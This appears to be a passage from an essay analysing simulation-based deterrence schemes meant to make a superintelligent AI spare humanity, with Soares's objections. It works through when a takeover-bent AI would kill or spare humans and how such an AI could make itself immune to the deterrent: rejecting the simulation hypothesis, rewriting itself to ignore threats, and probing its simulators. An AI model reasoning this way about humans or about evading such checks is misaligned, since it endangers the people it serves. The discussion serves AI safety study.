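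This answer works better against the imagined alien than against a rival with the same idea. After killing everyone, an AI could simulate its own past and reward the copies that were ruthless. Suppose a young AI assigns 20% probability to simulators who would give it ten planets for sparing humans, 15% to simulators who would give it ten planets for killing them, and 65% to being unsimulated, in which case sparing humans would lose it one planet. Sparing them then gains it a net 0.5 planets in expectation from the simulators but loses it 0.65 in expectation from the unsimulated case, so it kills them. If it assigned only 10% to the hostile simulators, it would spare them.

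However, a victorious paperclip maximizer has little reason to pay ten planets for this, because it gains only one planet if its younger self is ruthless. It would therefore pay at most about one. At a credence of 15%, that offer reduces the AI's net gain from sparing humans only from 2 planets to 1.85, still well above 0.65. Matolcsi argues more generally that humans would be hard to outbid because they care about the Earth far more than almost anyone else would. This reply is weaker if sparing humans causes a long delay, because the maximizer would then gain much more from ruthlessness.

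Another commenter asked whether we should start being kinder to crows, in case the simulators evolved from crows in a world where primates lost. Matolcsi answered that no crow 50 million years ago feared a primate takeover and resolved to reward primates that treated crows well. Many people today do fear that AI will take over.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that there may be a "cosmic host", which could include advanced civilizations, simulators or gods, whose preferences and agreements set norms for everyone else. He argues that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms, and that we should be humble about insisting on our own. An AI that followed this advice would not discount simulators. But it would treat humans well only if it concluded that the host wanted it to, so the advice doesn't resolve the concern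 about misanthropic capture.

### Whether humanity could pay

Soares's main objection is that in worlds where the AI wins, there may be too few surviving humans elsewhere to reward it. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance of survival because they are unsure how hard it is to build a safe AI, not because they think humanity survives in 20% of branches. If it is too hard for us, we will fail in nearly every branch that starts from the present.

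He considers a case where our survival would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. The surviving branches have a weight of about 2.6 × 10^-23. If they offered the AI everything they had, it would value the offer at about 2.6 × 10^30 paperclips, roughly the number that could be made from 400 Earths. That is more than the AI would lose by leaving Earth's matter alone, but far less than it would lose from a year's delay.

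Matolcsi first answers that the survivors don't have to come from a branch that splits from ours now. A civilization that split off 200 years ago could have the same idea and run the same simulations. Soares agrees that survival is much less rare in branches that split off decades ago, because chance would by then have produced different people. But those survivors would have many more doomed civilizations to rescue and less reason to care about ours.

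Another answer is that a figure like 2^-75 is hard to reconcile with working on AI safety. Whether a particular researcher was born depended partly on quantum chance. If that researcher's work lowers the risk by one in ten billion, quantum events a few decades ago can change our chance of survival by far more than 2^-75. This is a good argument against applying Soares's figure to a researcher's whole lifetime. He says he meant it as the point at which survivors would no longer have the resources for a star, not as an estimate of our chances, and that the true number depends on how late the branches split.

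The survivors need not be human. One commenter imagines three planets, each with a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, whose inhabitants all promise to bargain for the others' survival if they keep control. If the outcomes are independent, each planet's chance of survival rises to 87.5%. If all three are certain to win or lose together, it stays at 50%. Soares expects the outcomes to be strongly correlated. He also compares humanity to a lifelong smoker who wants to join an insurance pool after finding a tumor. The commenter replies that we would have wanted to join at age ten, before we started smoking, and that an updateless agent would honor such a deal. Soares doubts that competent civilizations would ignore what they know about us.

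Even if the survivors could hand over the promised planets, they might choose not to. Matolcsi wants to save Earth because he fears for his friends and family, but a million years after a happy ending he might prefer to fill those planets with new lives. A commenter said his promise would bind him no more than a child's promise to spend all his future money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on toys. He now promises only to support the scheme if nobody finds a serious reason against it. An AI that thought such promises had an even chance of being kept would still expect five planets for each one it gave up.

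The survivors also would not know exactly what the AI wanted. There may be thousands of possible AIs, some wanting paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi suggests picking an AI at random from those that humans might have built and rewarding that one. An AI that arises in one doomed world in a thousand would then be simulated in about one surviving world in a thousand, so its rarity would not lower its odds of being in a simulation. Soares first objected that simulators could not match the real distribution closely enough. He conceded that this objection was wrong after he and Matolcsi tried in private to settle the terms of a bet.

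He now thinks the proposal amounts to an AI selling its captives to aliens. Somebody may buy us, perhaps even out of kindness, but the buyers with the most use for human minds may not be the ones who would treat us best. He expects any future we got this way to be strange rather than nice.

### A threat or an offer

Soares also argues that some AIs should regard the scheme as a threat and ignore it. Suppose an AI cares about what fraction of its copies succeed. If only the original runs and it acts ruthlessly, that fraction is 1. If simulators run nine more copies and switch off every one that harms humans, the fraction for a ruthless AI falls to a tenth. The simulators have made the AI worse off than if they had run no copies, purely to change its behavior. They would have no reason to do this if they knew the AI would ignore the threat.

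A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, loses no real paperclips when its copies are switched off, and the ten planets are a clear gain. Matolcsi wants to make only offers of this kind, mainly for moral reasons. He thinks simulators should ensure that every being they create, including an AI that refuses to cooperate, is eventually glad to have existed.

An AI that is miserable but still determined to make paperclips could infer from that principle that decent simulators would never have created it. It would then conclude that it was unsimulated and could do as it liked. Matolcsi accepts this risk because he considers such an AI unlikely and the principle more important.

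### Agents that cannot be moved

An AI might refuse to give up a visible planet in exchange for a reward from unseen simulators. Matolcsi doubts that an AI with this attitude could take over the world, but he admits that some people are shrewd about politics and would never take a simulation argument seriously. The AI's refusal is close to the discount that Bostrom attributed to his paperclip maximizer.

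Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* lists six things that could make an AI "deterrence-proof". Most correspond to a discount on a term in the inequality p × k × S > C.

| What makes the AI immune | What it changes |
|---|---|
| It destroys the world before it considers that it may be simulated | Nothing, because it never makes the comparison |
| It departs from Bayesian reasoning and rejects the simulation hypothesis | Lowers p |
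| Its makers program in the axiom that its world is real | Sets p to zero |
| It evolves a rule to act as though it is not simulated | Excludes the scenario from its choices, whatever p is |
| It decides to create many simulated copies of itself | Lowers p for simulators who want restraint |
| Its goal covers only things outside any simulation, or forbids it to give in to manipulation | Lowers S, or raises C |

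The fifth row applies to an evidential decision theorist, which treats its own decisions as evidence about where it is. If it decides to run a million copies of its younger self, that decision makes it more likely to be one of those copies. It then has less reason to fear being in a simulation run by someone else.

If an AI's goal covers only the world outside the simulation, simulators can still influence it by offering to advance that goal there. A goal that also treats giving in to manipulation as bad in itself would prevent this. But the AI would then have to refuse offers that benefit everyone, unless its makers could define manipulation precisely enough to exclude such offers.

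Michael Vassar commented that the AI might also find some other kind of simulator more likely, or chase a small chance of an infinite payoff that was available only if it was unsimulated. It might also value what it achieves as a fraction of what is possible. Nelson accepted these points and passed on a suggestion that an AI could perform enormous calculations to see whether its simulators could keep up. He expected the strategy to fail, but still thought it might be worth attempting because the stakes were so high.

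### When it pays to become immune

An AI that can rewrite itself could choose to become immune to threats. A commenter on Nelson's proposal worked out when immunity would help the AI complete its calculation. Let Pb be its chance of success if it ignores threats and takes over the Earth, Pg its chance if it complies, and Pn the probability that it is not in a simulation.

If the AI makes itself immune, it succeeds with probability Pb when it is unsimulated, and never succeeds in a simulation because the simulators switch it off. Its overall chance is therefore Pb × Pn. If it stays open to the threat and complies, its chance is Pg in either case. Immunity is better when

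Pb × Pn > Pg

Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of success if it takes over the Earth and a 95% chance (Pg) if it leaves humans alone. It gains from immunity only if Pn, its credence that it is not in Nelson's simulation, is above 0.95/0.99, or about 96%. A credence of just over 4% that it is in the simulation is therefore enough to deter it. If humans were quite likely to switch it off, so that Pg was only 50%, it would become immune unless its credence in the simulation was above about 49%. So the threat works best when humans aren't dangerous to the AI.

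The same inequality determines whether an AI that is not immune should refuse to comply. Rewriting itself improves its chances only if the simulators react to the change. Another commenter argued that they would. The AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world. Anyone simulating it would see this, realize that the threat was useless and perhaps not make it.

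But the simulators could foresee this plan too, and decide to switch off every ruthless copy whether or not it had made itself immune. If the AI expected that, it would have no reason to become immune. Each side would like to commit first, but neither can observe the other committing.

Suppose there is a probability *r* that the simulators give up when they foresee immunity. In that case they run no simulation, and the AI is unsimulated. Its chance of success if it becomes immune is then

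*r* × Pb + (1 − *r*) × Pb × Pn

With Pb at 99%, Pg at 95% and Pn at 50%, this exceeds Pg only if *r* is above about 92%, so the AI would have to be very confident that the simulators would back down.

Immunity to offers is even less attractive. Simulators who foresee that an AI will refuse an offer of ten planets can decline to simulate it, and the AI loses the chance to get the planets. An AI would do best to ignore threats and accept offers, but to tell the two apart it has to know what the simulators would have done if they had not hoped to influence it.

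### Whether the AI would keep its discount

An AI that can rewrite itself to become immune to threats can presumably also remove a discount its designers gave it. It would decide whether to do so using its current credences, goals and decision rule.

A discount in the prior looks stable by that test. Suppose the AI has a credence of 10^-20 in simulators who offer 10^60 paperclips if it gives up the 10^53 it could make here. If it raised this credence to one half, it would accept the offer. By its present credences, accepting would gain it 10^40 paperclips in expectation and lose it almost 10^53, so it keeps the prior. If the credence is exactly zero, the AI sees no benefit in changing the credence. The AI would still let ordinary evidence raise a credence of 10^-20, so this discount can gradually disappear without the AI deciding to remove it.

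A discount built into the AI's goals is also stable by this test, but simulators could give the AI a reason to change it. An AI that values only steel paperclips in the base world would adopt a different goal if the simulators offered enough of those paperclips in return, because the trade would serve its current goal.

Matolcsi's scheme depends on a change of this kind. The AI adopts a rule against harming humans because it expects to gain ten planets, although it knows it may later discover that it is unsimulated and could have used the Earth. One commenter found it puzzling that an agent should bind a later self who knows more. It does so because simulators check whether the rule will last before they reward the AI, so an AI that planned to drop the rule would get nothing. Making the rule last is hard, because the AI would have to align its own successors, which its makers failed to do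 with it.

A rule to ignore small probabilities is less stable. Suppose the AI ignores anything less likely than one in 10,000, and has a credence of one in 20,000 that simulators will reward its restraint with 10^60 paperclips. It is about to run a test that is certain to detect such simulators if they exist, but has a one in 5,000 chance of a false alarm if they don't. A positive result would raise its credence to about 20%, and it would then hold back in the hope of the reward.

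Before the test, however, the AI ignores the reward because the chance that the simulators exist is below its threshold, but it counts the 10^53 paperclips it would lose by holding back after a false alarm, because the chance of that is above the threshold. Its rule therefore favors expanding whatever the test shows, and it would rewrite itself beforehand to make sure that it did. Its designers wanted it to ignore simulators only while the simulators were improbable, but it would go on ignoring them after finding good evidence that they exist.
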